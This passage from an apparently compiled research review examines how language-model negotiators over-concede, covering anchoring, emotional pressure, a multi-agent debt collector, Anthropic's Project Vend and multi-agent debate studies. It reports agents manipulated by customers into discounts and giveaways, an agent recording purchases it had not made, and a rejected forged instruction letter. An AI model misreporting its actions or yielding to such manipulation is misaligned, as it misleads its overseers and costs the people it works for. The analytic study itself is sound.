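| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The high opening raised the price by 26 to 44 percentage points, and warning the buyer reversed only part of the increase. In 32 of the 50 cases that Takenami and colleagues examined, the GPT-4o buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening than without it, despite paying more. These buyers did not violate their instructions, because the prompts gave them a target price but no limit.

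Anchoring may not explain all of this. In one example, the seller of an apartment had a target of $2,550. Without the instruction, the seller opened at that price and settled for $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. If the two sides had met halfway between their openings, raising the seller's by $200 would have raised the final price by $100, but it rose by $300. The buyer's idea of a fair price may have shifted, or the instruction may have made the seller tougher throughout. A test with a scripted seller that changed only its opening price would distinguish between these explanations.

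Buyers that reasoned before answering resisted a high opening offer better, but not always. Against a GPT-4o seller that opened high, OpenAI's o1 lost 28 points and GPT-4o lost 27. With a warning, o1 lost 14 points and GPT-4o lost 22. QwQ, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, lost 18 points, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5, and lost none when warned.

Takenami and colleagues found no correlation between a buyer's assigned agreeableness and the effect of the high opening. This suggests that anchoring and agreeableness are separate problems. But agreeable buyers might have paid more in every condition, and measuring the difference between conditions would not show that.

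### Debtors who plead or rage

In *EmoDebt*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) worried that debtors could feign anger or distress to win concessions from a language model. They generated 100 fictional debts and had a creditor and a debtor, both language models, negotiate how soon the debtor would pay. Their remedy gives the creditor an emotion to express on each turn, such as sadness or anger. A table of probabilities determines which emotion comes next, and a search procedure adjusts the table after trial negotiations.

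| Creditor and debtor | Talks ending in a deal, without → with EmoDebt | Agreed time as a multiple of the creditor's target, without → with EmoDebt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% → 99.7% | 8.3 → 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini | 83.8% → 95.9% | 10.4 → 1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% → 69.3% | 11.8 → 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-mini | 55.5% → 72.7% | 9.7 → 3.7 |

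At these rates, an ordinary creditor that wanted its money in 30 days would have settled for somewhere between 249 and 354. Judged against its own target, that is a huge concession. (The success rates are less certain. Long and colleagues' text gives 68.2% for the first pair without EmoDebt, and their headline improvement of 46.2% depends on that lower figure.)

The experiment can't show that the debtors' emotions caused these concessions, because it doesn't compare emotional debtors with neutral ones. Long and colleagues say in one place that the debtors used no emotional strategy and in another that they tested seven. They varied the creditor's tone instead. Even random changes in the creditor's emotion cut the agreed time in the first pair from 8.3 to 3.6 times the target, although fewer talks ended in a deal.

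Outside negotiation, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared simulated users who repeated the same demand plainly with users who repeated it after an emotional opening. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, and emotional appeals succeeded slightly less often. The emotions included joy, despair and anxiety but not anger, which may matter more in debt collection. In DebtBench, confrontational debtors got larger discounts than helpless ones, but the two groups differed in more than tone, so the effect of anger alone is unknown.

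### Leniency as obedience

Some instructions ask for leniency. A model acting as a debt collector may be told to limit the lender's loss and also to reduce the burden on the debtor. Wang and colleagues allowed the collectors they tested to ease the terms in cases of severe hardship, so some of their leniency may have come from following instructions.

Permission to be lenient can't be the whole explanation, because the two finance professionals worked from the same instructions and conceded less. It also doesn't explain why confrontational debtors got the larger discounts in DebtBench. A direct test would be to run the same collectors with and without that permission. Cooperative instructions had a large effect in Jiang and Akçakır's role-plays, which suggests the test would be worth doing.

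A request for mutual agreement may also influence a model. Albayaydh and Zhao asked pairs of agents to "negotiate a division you both find acceptable". In the basic version of the task, the agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. The first agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally would earn the pair 300 points, or 75% of the 400 they would earn if each agent took all of the good it preferred. In 30 negotiations per model, copies of Llama 3.1 8B reached agreements worth 75.3% of the maximum on average, and copies of Llama 4 Scout reached agreements worth 76.1%.

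Albayaydh and Zhao use the term *fairness anchoring* for a habit of splitting things evenly because it sounds fair. They link it to premature concession and suggest sycophancy as a possible cause. But they didn't measure premature concession, and they say their experiments don't test the cause. Their score also can't identify an even split. If the first agent gets *a* units of A and *b* units of B, the total is 300 + *a* − *b*. An agent that gave up 80 units of each good would have conceded far too much, but the total would be 300, the same as for an even split. The scores show that the models missed profitable trades, which is a different fault from giving too much away.

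### Can't or won't?

In the house sale, GPT-4o-mini yielded as a seller but held firm as a buyer, which agreeableness alone doesn't predict. The seller doesn't always give way, either. In the Craigslist negotiations without special instructions, GPT-4o's prices were closer to the seller's target and Llama 3's were closer to the buyer's. Agreeableness could still contribute, but something else must determine which side gives way. Possible factors include who opens first, the target each prompt sets, and what the model has learned about how buyers and sellers talk.

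The evidence separates some causes. Llama 3.1 8B's bids show that a model can mishandle a number when nobody is pressuring it, and the professionals' results show that lenient instructions don't explain the whole gap between models and people. It is much harder to separate a tendency to please from a lack of bargaining skill. Either would make a model open weakly and accept too soon, and training on negotiation outcomes could fix either.

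Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that much of what looked like sycophancy on logic puzzles was inability to solve them. They checked whether each model could solve a puzzle before the user pushed a wrong answer. On the hardest puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't find the solution but only 3.5% of the time when they could. With reasoning at its maximum, the two models they retested never gave in on these puzzles.

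A similar test for bargaining would be to prompt a model privately for what it should offer next, then compare the answer with the message it sends the buyer. If the model holds its price in the private answer but concedes in the message, agreeableness is the likelier cause. If it concedes in both, it is probably bad at judging what to offer.

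## How do planning and judging agents change a debt negotiation?

Wang and colleagues suspected that their debt collectors conceded too much because the models focused on harmony and agreement and overlooked whether the terms made sense. Their remedy, *Multi-Agent Debt Negotiation* (MADeN), splits the collector into three agents, only one of which talks to the debtor. With a large Qwen model, it closed most of the gap between the model and the two finance professionals. With a small Qwen model, it also recovered more money, but it left debtors so much worse off that the overall benefit depends on how the score weights each side.

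### One agent talks and two work on the terms

In each test, all three agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. Like the single-model collector, they have no access to the debtor's accounts, so the two extra agents add no information to the negotiation.

A negotiation runs as follows:

1. The *communicating agent* opens the conversation and asks why the debtor hasn't paid.
2. Once the debtor has explained, the *planning agent* puts them in one of four categories and sets a frame for the terms.
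3. The communicating agent drafts a message and a formal action, such as asking for six instalments.
4. The *judging agent* comments on the latest round, including the draft.
5. The communicating agent revises the draft and sends it.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat on each turn until the two sides agree or run out of turns. The debtor never sees the plan, the comments or the first draft.

The planning agent sorts debtors by what they own now and what they are likely to earn.

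| Category | Present assets | Future prospects | Discount | Upfront payment | Instalments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Yes | Not specified | Normal |
| 2 | Normal | Low | None | Large and soon | Moderate period |
| 3 | Normal | Normal | None | Large | Short period |
| 4 | Low | Normal | None | Possibly reduced | Long period |

Only debtors with few assets and poor prospects should get a discount. Those who are short of cash but earn a normal income should get more time to pay. Most of the fourteen models made concessions to the wrong debtors, and this scheme addresses that fault if the planning agent sorts debtors correctly.

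The judging agent considers whether the debtor's story matches the proposed terms, whether the collector's proposal is reasonable, and whether either side is conceding too much or being too stubborn. Its prompt favours the lender, although Wang and colleagues describe the agent as completely neutral. They instruct it to pay particular attention to excessive concessions by the collector, especially discounts, and both sample comments in the prompt are objections to a discount.

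The communicating agent has the same prompt as the ordinary single-model collector. The prompt includes a warning that a neutral judge may evaluate the collector's decisions, although no judge took part in the single model's negotiations.

### A debtor asks for 10% off

Wang and colleagues illustrate the design with a man who owes 15,000 yuan and is 39 days late. He says that an investment failed, he doesn't have much money and he would like to take his time repaying. The planning agent concludes that he has few assets but fairly normal prospects, so he can have longer instalments but no discount. The communicating agent then asks for six monthly instalments at no discount. The planning agent's description of him fits category 4, but it labels him category 2, for which the rules require pressing for a large payment straight away.

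The debtor accepts the six months but asks for 10% off. Despite the plan, the communicating agent drafts an offer of 5% off, which would cost the lender 750 yuan. The judging agent objects that the debtor has already had favourable treatment on the instalments and shouldn't get a discount as well. The communicating agent drops the offer and tells him that the lender can't reduce the debt. He accepts this, and they agree that he will pay 20% (3,000 yuan) within seven days and the rest over six months, at 2,000 yuan a month before interest.

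In this example, the plan alone wasn't enough, because the communicating agent departed from it as soon as the debtor asked for a discount. The judging agent's reasoning is a little odd, because the lender prefers plans of three or six months, so offering six months was little concession. The main concession was the upfront payment, since the lender normally wants at least 25%. The example doesn't give the debtor's finances, so it's unclear whether he needed the discount or could have paid more.

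### Most of the gain came from the judge

Wang and colleagues ran an *ablation*, a test that removes parts of a system, to find out what each agent contributed. The collector was Qwen-2.5-72B. The Comprehensive Collection Index in the table again gives the creditor's score four times the weight of the debtor's.

| Collector | Creditor's Recovery Index | Debtor's Health Index | Comprehensive Collection Index |
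|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.746 |
| Planning only | 0.766 | 0.335 | 0.610 |
| Judging only | 0.840 | 0.648 | 0.793 |
| MADeN (both) | 0.847 | 0.706 | 0.814 |
| Two professionals | 0.861 | 0.740 | 0.834 |

MADeN raised the combined score by 0.068, about three quarters of the gap between the single model and the professionals. The judging agent alone produced 0.100 of the 0.107-point improvement for the lender. Adding the planning agent gave the lender only another 0.007 but raised debtor health by 0.058.

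MADeN's design probably improved the choice of terms as well as making the collector firmer. The strongest evidence is that it scored slightly higher for the creditor than GPT-4o, the best of the fourteen single models at recovering money, and much higher for the debtor (0.706 against 0.580). None of the fourteen matched it on both measures.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper gives two scores for the same model working alone. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.764 in the comparison of fourteen models but 0.746 in the ablation. The two indices that make up the score also differ, so a change in weighting can't explain the difference, and Wang and colleagues don't comment on it. The gain is 0.068 when measured from the lower score but 0.050 when measured from the higher one. The difference of 0.018 between the two scores is also almost as large as the 0.021 gained by adding the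 planning agent to the judging agent.

Wang and colleagues also changed the headline improvement from nearly 10% in an earlier version of the paper to 6.24% in the published one, although the results table stayed the same. A rise from 0.746 to 0.814 is 9.1%. The 6.24% figure matches the smaller model's rise from 0.737 to 0.783.

### Why did a plan alone hurt debtors?

The planning agent on its own cut the debtors' score from 0.771 to 0.335, far below the score of any of the fourteen single models. If nothing else had changed, a drop that large would mean that the average debtor spent about eleven more days in the worst financial tier. The lender's score rose by only 0.026 points.

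Wang and colleagues don't explain this result, but their prompt for the planning agent suggests a reason. They ask the agent for a strict frame to protect the collector from pressure to give large discounts, long instalment periods or low upfront payments. The examples are strict too. In one, a debtor with weak earning prospects owes 14,000 yuan and has 8,000, and the recommended plan is to take 40% at once and the rest over six months.

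The upfront payment of 5,600 yuan leaves this debtor with 2,400, and each instalment is 1,400 before interest. If he can save 500 yuan a month, he has 1,500 left after the first instalment, which puts him in the worst tier. He has 600 left after the second, so he can't pay the third.

In another example, a debtor with good income prospects owes 40,000 yuan and has 12,000. Paying 25% of the debt leaves her with 2,000, right at the edge of the worst tier, and she must then pay 5,000 a month for six months. She belongs in category 4, for which the rules recommend a long instalment period, but six months is the second-shortest of the six options. A planning agent that imitated these examples would push many debtors close to the limit of what they could pay.

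Harsh terms could also explain why the lender gained so little. They bring money in faster, but more plans may fail, and a failed plan counts as no recovery. In a test with 50 debtors, each failure would lower the Creditor's Recovery Index by about 0.01.

Misclassification could also have caused some of the harm. The planning agent has to judge a debtor's assets and prospects from a short explanation, and a person who says only that an investment failed has revealed little about either. If the agent overestimates someone's income, the collector follows the wrong frame for the rest of the conversation. The study doesn't report how often the planning agent chose the right category, although this could be checked against the simulated debtors' known finances.

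The judging agent may have limited both kinds of damage. Wang and colleagues ask it whether the terms fit the debtor's circumstances and whether the collector is being too stubborn, so it could object when a strict plan no longer made sense. That would explain why planning hurt debtors on its own but helped them slightly when combined with judging. But the ablation reports only the three indices, so it doesn't show how many plans failed, or whether the planning agent ruined a few debtors or made many a little poorer.

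Planning worked better in the business-school exercises than in MADeN, perhaps because Zhu and colleagues' planner wrote a new goal for every round. MADeN's planning agent sets its frame near the start, when it has the least information about the debtor.

### Training one model to bargain like three

Wang and colleagues also tried to train a single model to provide the benefits of MADeN. They used Qwen-2.5-7B because they didn't have enough memory to train the larger model.

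To produce training data, the larger model negotiated several times with each of a group of simulated debtors who weren't in the test set, under neutral, gentle, strict and motivational instructions. The negotiations it conducted alone became the *direct data*, and those it conducted as MADeN became the *multi-agent data*. The researchers removed the plans and the judging agent's comments from the multi-agent data. They discarded incomplete and poor negotiations, kept the best for each debtor according to the Comprehensive Collection Index, and then kept the top 60% of those.

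This selection gave the small model an advantage in training that MADeN lacked. The researchers chose conversations using an index that depends on the debtor's hidden accounts, so the model learned from examples whose terms happened to suit the debtor's real finances, even though it never had access to the accounts itself.

They then trained the model in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learned to imitate the good replies. In *direct preference optimisation*, it learned to make a good reply more likely relative to a bad reply to the same message. The small model produced the bad replies under sabotaged prompts, some of which told it to approve requests without further consideration or to set the repayment period at 24 months without negotiating. The preference training therefore used over-concession as an example of what to avoid.

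Each of the four training sets contained 437 pairs. The table compares the four trained models with the untrained model, working alone and as MADeN. The discounts come from dividing the recovery rate by the success rate.

| Collector (all Qwen-2.5-7B) | Average discount in successful plans | Days to repay 25% | Days to repay all | Creditor's Recovery Index | Debtor's Health Index | Comprehensive Collection Index, as published |
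|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 11.1% | 46 | 437 | 0.731 | 0.793 | 0.737 |
| MADeN, untrained | 0.8% | 22 | 329 | 0.828 | 0.525 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuning, direct data | 8.1% | 34 | 397 | 0.763 | 0.429 | 0.708 |
| Fine-tuning, multi-agent data | 6.4% | 29 | 371 | 0.779 | 0.587 | 0.755 |
| Preference training, direct data | 9.3% | 30 | 386 | 0.787 | 0.623 | 0.766 |
| Preference training, multi-agent data | 11.0% | 24 | 422 | 0.787 | 0.632 | 0.768 |

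MADeN is clearly the best option if the only aim is to concede less. It almost eliminated discounts, halved the time to recover the first quarter of the debt and shortened full repayment by more than three months. Its average discount was smaller than the 1.5% that the professionals gave.

But much of this improvement came from leaving debtors worse off. They spent an average of 6.7 days in the worst tier, compared with 2.8 under the single model and 3.8 under the professionals. Switching from a single model to MADeN lowered debtor health by 0.065 points with the larger model and 0.268 with the smaller one. The smaller model may have been worse at judging which debtors could pay, in which case asking everyone for more would hurt the poorest ones.

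Preference training on multi-agent data made the model collect the first quarter of the debt much sooner, but its discounts were as large as before and it took almost as long to recover the whole debt. The training therefore corrected only part of the over-concession, even though it contrasted good replies with excessively generous ones.

Multi-agent data raised the combined score from 0.708 to 0.755 in fine-tuning, which supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that it is better for training. In preference training, the source of the good replies made almost no difference, with scores of 0.766 and 0.768. Both preference-trained models scored higher than both fine-tuned ones, so the contrast between good and bad replies may explain most of the improvement.

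### The gain depends on the weights

By the published scores, MADeN beat the best trained version of the small model by 0.783 to 0.768. But these scores don't follow the paper's formula. The untrained model's combined score is 0.737 in this comparison and 0.743 in the comparison of fourteen models, even though its recovery, timing and health figures are the same in both.

The difference comes from θ, which sets the creditor's weight in the combined index. The paper sets θ at 2, which gives the creditor four times the debtor's weight. But the scores in the training comparison fit θ = 3, to within 0.001 for all six collectors, and that value gives the creditor nine times the debtor's weight.

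Recalculating the scores from the published indices with θ = 2 gives:

- Single model: 5 × 0.731 × 0.793 / (0.731 + 4 × 0.793) = 0.743
- MADeN: 5 × 0.828 × 0.525 / (0.828 + 4 × 0.525) = 0.742
- Preference training on multi-agent data: 5 × 0.787 × 0.632 / (0.787 + 4 × 0.632) = 0.750

With the stated weights, MADeN no longer improves the small model, and the best trained model leads narrowly. The next table shows the same recalculation for all six collectors, along with the results for equal weights.

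| Collector (all Qwen-2.5-7B) | Equal weights (θ = 1) | Creditor counts four times (θ = 2, as stated) | Creditor counts nine times (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.737 |
| MADeN, untrained | 0.643 | 0.742 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuning, direct data | 0.549 | 0.660 | 0.708 |
| Fine-tuning, multi-agent data | 0.670 | 0.731 | 0.754 |
| Preference training, direct data | 0.695 | 0.748 | 0.767 |
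| Preference training, multi-agent data | 0.701 | 0.750 | 0.768 |

With equal weights, every attempt to improve the small model made its score worse.

The exact weight at which MADeN begins to help is easy to find. If the creditor's index counts *w* times as much as the debtor's, MADeN beats the single model when

*w* × (1/0.731 − 1/0.828) > 1/0.525 − 1/0.793.

This gives *w* > 4.02, while the paper's formula uses a weight of 4. A lender who cared slightly more about recovery than the formula assumes would prefer MADeN to the single model.

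The larger model's result is sturdier. Its published scores do fit θ = 2, and MADeN stays ahead when both sides count equally:

- Single model: 2 × 0.740 × 0.771 / (0.740 + 0.771) = 0.755
- MADeN: 2 × 0.847 × 0.706 / (0.847 + 0.706) = 0.770

The gain shrinks from 0.068 to about 0.015, but MADeN still scores higher than the single model whenever the creditor's index has at least 0.7 times the weight of the debtor's. The judging agent alone is more sensitive to the weights. With equal weights it scores 0.732, below the single model, and it matches the single model only at a creditor's weight of about 1.5. Planning alone falls to 0.466.

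Even the larger model's advantage with equal weights nearly disappears if the single model's indices come from the comparison of fourteen models instead of the ablation. The single model then scores 0.766, and MADeN leads by less than 0.005.

### A judge can also reward concessions

A judge doesn't necessarily make a debt collector firmer. Yang and colleagues used a judge to train DebtGPT, a single model based on Qwen3-8B. On each turn, the model generated several replies, and a language-model judge scored them for respect and empathy, transparency, and feasibility. The researchers gave the judge the list in forward and reverse order so that no reply would benefit from its position.

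The researchers also simulated the rest of each conversation with a debtor, starting from the best replies, and scored the final agreement and the debtor's experience. They then used preference optimisation to favour the replies that led to better results. To test whether the simulations mattered, they trained another version using only the judge's scores. The discounts again come from dividing the collection rate by the share of talks that ended in a deal.

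| Collector | Talks ending in a deal | Collection rate | Average discount in those deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 73.2% | 69.4% | 5.2% |
| Trained on the judge's scores alone | 77.3% | 65.4% | 15.4% |
| DebtGPT | 84.1% | 79.5% | 5.4% |

The version trained on the judge's scores alone closed more deals than the untrained model but gave discounts three times as large. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model conceding for short-term likability. None of the judge's three criteria measured how much a concession cost the lender, and a generous offer can easily look empathetic and feasible. MADeN's judging agent, by contrast, uses a prompt that singles out excessive concessions.

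DebtGPT shows the benefit of considering the end of the negotiation. Its collection rate was higher than the untrained model's because it reached more agreements, though its discounts were no smaller. It held out for full repayment from Leo, the unemployed debtor to whom Qwen3-8B gave a discount, but the averages don't show that it did this more generally.

### More calls for each message

MADeN uses more computing power than a single model. A single collector needs one call to the model on each turn. MADeN needs one call for the plan, one for the opening and three for each later turn (a draft, a comment and a revision). In a negotiation with eight collector turns, that would be 23 calls instead of 8, and the debtor would wait for three calls before most replies. Wang and colleagues don't report the cost or delay.

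A trained model avoids this extra computation because it needs only one call per turn once it is in use. Each training run took about five minutes on a server with eight A100 graphics processors, but producing and ranking the example negotiations beforehand took additional computing time.

The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs for MADeN or the trained models, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real. As in the main benchmark, the averages in days suggest a test on only about 50 debtors, so MADeN's 96% success rate and the single model's 98% would differ by one debtor. The large changes, such as the harm from planning alone and the small model's fall in discounts under MADeN, are unlikely to be chance. But chance could easily explain the 0.008-point gap between the best trained small model and MADeN at the stated weights, or the larger model's 0.015-point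 gain with equal weights.

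## Is it the second agent that helps?

The judging agent in MADeN made the debt collector firmer, but adding it changed three things. The collector got a second opinion on each draft. Each turn took three model calls instead of one. Wang and colleagues also added an instruction, because they call the judge neutral but prompt it to watch for a collector who concedes too much. A firm could give a single agent the extra calls and the instruction, so it matters which change made the collector firmer.

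### The missing control

Wang and colleagues tested the ordinary single model and the model with a judging agent. They didn't test the three versions in between.

| Collector | Calls per turn | Has the judge's warning | Has a separate judge | In the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single model | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Single model with the warning | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Single model that revises its own drafts | 3 | No | No | No |
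| Single model that revises its own drafts, with the warning | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Model with a judging agent | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most useful control would be the single model that has the warning and revises its own drafts. On each turn it would draft a message, check it against the judge's questions and revise it, and the debtor would see only the revision. If this collector recovered as much money as the one with a judging agent, the lender wouldn't need a second agent. The other two versions would show the separate effects of the warning and the extra calls.

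A general reminder at the start of the talks seems to do little. The collector's ordinary prompt already stressed that concessions cost the lender money, and telling the model to be strict barely changed its score. But neither instruction is the same as a warning that arrives after the model has drafted a particular offer.

Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain MADeN's gain either. When Liang and Xu gave GPT-5.2 more time to reason, the two sides divided the surplus as before. But a judge's criteria can have a large effect. Yang and colleagues trained a debt collector using only the scores of a judge that rated empathy and feasibility, and this tripled the discounts. MADeN's gain therefore most likely comes from the instruction to check each draft for excessive concessions. This is an inference from different experiments, and the control would test it directly.

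### One model in every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) comes closest to this control, though it doesn't cover negotiation. It concerns systems in which every agent runs on the same model, as in MADeN. The agents in such a system differ only in their prompts and the messages they read, so a single agent can play all the roles in one conversation. It receives the planner's instructions and writes a plan, then receives the judge's instructions and writes comments, and so on.

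The paper proves that the two arrangements produce the same results if the model receives the same prompt and messages at each step and generates its words by the same rule, and if any tools behave predictably. The proof is simple, because the two systems then make identical calls to the same model.

In the experiments, the single agent generally performed as well as the separate agents, even though seeing everything it had written in its earlier roles might have made it worse at criticising itself. It also needed less computation, because it could reuse computation on text it had already processed. The experiments mainly used GPT-4o-mini, on tasks such as coding, mathematics, answering questions and planning trips.

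None of these tasks had an opponent trying to change the model's mind. A debtor's pleas might influence a judge less if the judge works in a separate conversation and reads only the proposed terms. MADeN doesn't test this, because its judge reads the latest round of the talks.

### A shopkeeper with a boss

The fullest account of a second agent outside a simulation is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which put a model in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock and set the prices. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it to ask for products and bargain over prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped run the shop.

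In the first phase, an agent named Claudius, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop alone and lost money. Anthropic reports that customers talked it into offering many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some products away, including a tungsten cube, and sold other cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking its costs. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

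Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. But Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A wish to please the customer can't explain that mistake, because accepting the offer would have pleased the customer.

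For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash. The CEO set sales targets, discussed strategy with Claudius and told it to get approval for all financial decisions. It also set a minimum profit margin of 50%. Anthropic hoped this pressure would stop the indiscriminate discounts and giveaways.

| Measure | Change after Anthropic introduced the CEO |
|---|---|
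| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests for lenient treatment of customers | CEO approved about eight for each one it refused |

Discounts and giveaways fell under the CEO, but the shop may have saved little or nothing once refunds are counted, because a full refund on a $10 product costs it as much as five 20% discounts. The CEO refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency, which implies that it approved more than 800, at eight approvals per refusal. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite the CEO.

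The figures don't show how many of these concessions were mistakes. Some customers may have deserved refunds, and Claudius may have sent the CEO mostly reasonable requests. The shop also expanded to New York and London during the second phase, and more sales would bring more refunds even if the agents were no more generous. Anthropic reports how the counts changed, but not the amounts of money or the rates per sale.

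### Rules and prices instead of a manager

Anthropic says the CEO failed because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. For example, when an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

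Fixed procedures helped more than the second agent did. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research each new product's price and delivery time before making an offer. Customers faced higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes became more realistic. The inventory system also began showing what Claudius had paid for each item, so Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss. Another tool let it collect payment before placing an order.

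Another agent, Clothius, was more successful than the CEO. It designed and sold custom clothing and other merchandise, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Anthropic credits this clear division of work. Clothius seems to have helped because it took over a separate job, whereas the CEO supervised work Claudius was already doing.

The shop wasn't a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and changed the prompts and tools along the way. Customers also began to tire of pressing for deals. Any of these changes could have reduced discounts even without a CEO. The people who ran the project judged that procedures helped more than the CEO, but they didn't test the two separately.

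### Later shops

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said the original vending machine had done so well after six months that it was becoming boring, and that the simpler the business, the better the agents performed.

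Before a conference in Arizona, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. It rejected a forged letter with instructions to treat a request as official. But it lost track of several orders when many requests arrived at once, and it recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

The larger businesses have done worse. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November. It recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop that has no customers and is losing money fast. These losses don't show that the agents concede too much, because a shop without customers would lose money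 at any price.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports a problem more relevant to supervision. Luna, the agent managing the San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. An agent that forgets its own rules can't reliably enforce them on another agent.

According to Slashdot, *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the vending agent into giving away its entire stock. Anthropic had let them test both the first-phase and second-phase set-ups, so the lack of a CEO agent alone can't explain the giveaway.

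### Debate against a fair baseline

Researchers have run much better-controlled tests of whether extra agents help, mostly on questions with known answers. The usual design is *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After one or more rounds, the copies vote on a final answer or a judge chooses one.

The result depends heavily on the comparison. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. (They later retitled the paper *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*.) On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o-mini scored as follows:

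- One direct answer: 65.3%
- One answer after the prompt "Let's think step by step": 80.7%
- A vote among several step-by-step answers: 82.1%
- The simplest form of debate: 74.7%

A one-line instruction to a single agent did better than debate, even though debate looks like a large improvement over a direct answer. Across all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, no debate method beat step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of cases. MADeN's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of extra agents from the effect of instructions, because Wang and colleagues gave the judge's instruction only to the system with more agents.

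In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the benefit of having several answers from the benefit of discussing them. They treated five agents' first answers as votes and counted them before any debate. The table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five agents, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
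| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds with a central agent combining the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting was better than every kind of debate in the table and used less computation. Longer debates did worse than shorter ones. The team managed by a central agent also did worse than a single agent working alone.

Choi, Zhu and Li use a model of how agents change their beliefs to explain why discussion might not help. Suppose an agent's belief has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong ones, so it puts 60% of its belief on the right answer. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, three are right and two are wrong. Adding these to its weights gives 9 and 6, which is still 60% on the right answer. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value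 equals its present value, a *martingale*. In this model, a particular debate can move agents towards or away from the right answer, but discussion doesn't bring them closer to it on average.

This model assumes that agents count one another's answers without weighing the arguments behind them. If agents recognised good arguments, debate could do better. In one extension, where the agents had different professional roles, two rounds of debate reached 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. On school mathematics, however, debate fell to 80.3%, while voting reached 93.7%.

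The researchers also tested discussions that did have a push towards the truth, using the answer key to prevent agents from abandoning a right answer. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, but Claudius's purchase records served a similar purpose because they gave it a fact to check a price against, which another agent's opinion couldn't provide.

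### Equal amounts of thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and each of five multi-agent designs the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the pieces of text a model produces while reasoning. One design used a planner and a series of workers, and another had two agents criticise each other's answers. Answering each question required linking several facts.

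With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate scored 37.0% on average and the single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent scored 39.0% and debate 38.0%. At every limit above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. If *C* is everything the single agent can read, *M* is the messages that other agents write from it and *Y* is the correct answer, then

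*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its text perfectly. Real models can overlook things in long or confusing documents, and then a planner or reviewer may help by picking out what matters. That could apply to a long negotiation, in which a collector may lose track of its original terms.

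Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found a similar pattern after re-examining nine studies, including the three just described. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from one model, but the advantage disappeared or reversed in 53 of them when the baseline was a set of independent answers instead. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion doesn't describe research on multi-agent systems as a whole.

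Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three ways in which communication between agents could add something:

- The agents have different information.
- An outside check can tell good changes from bad ones.
- The agents run on different models that make different mistakes.

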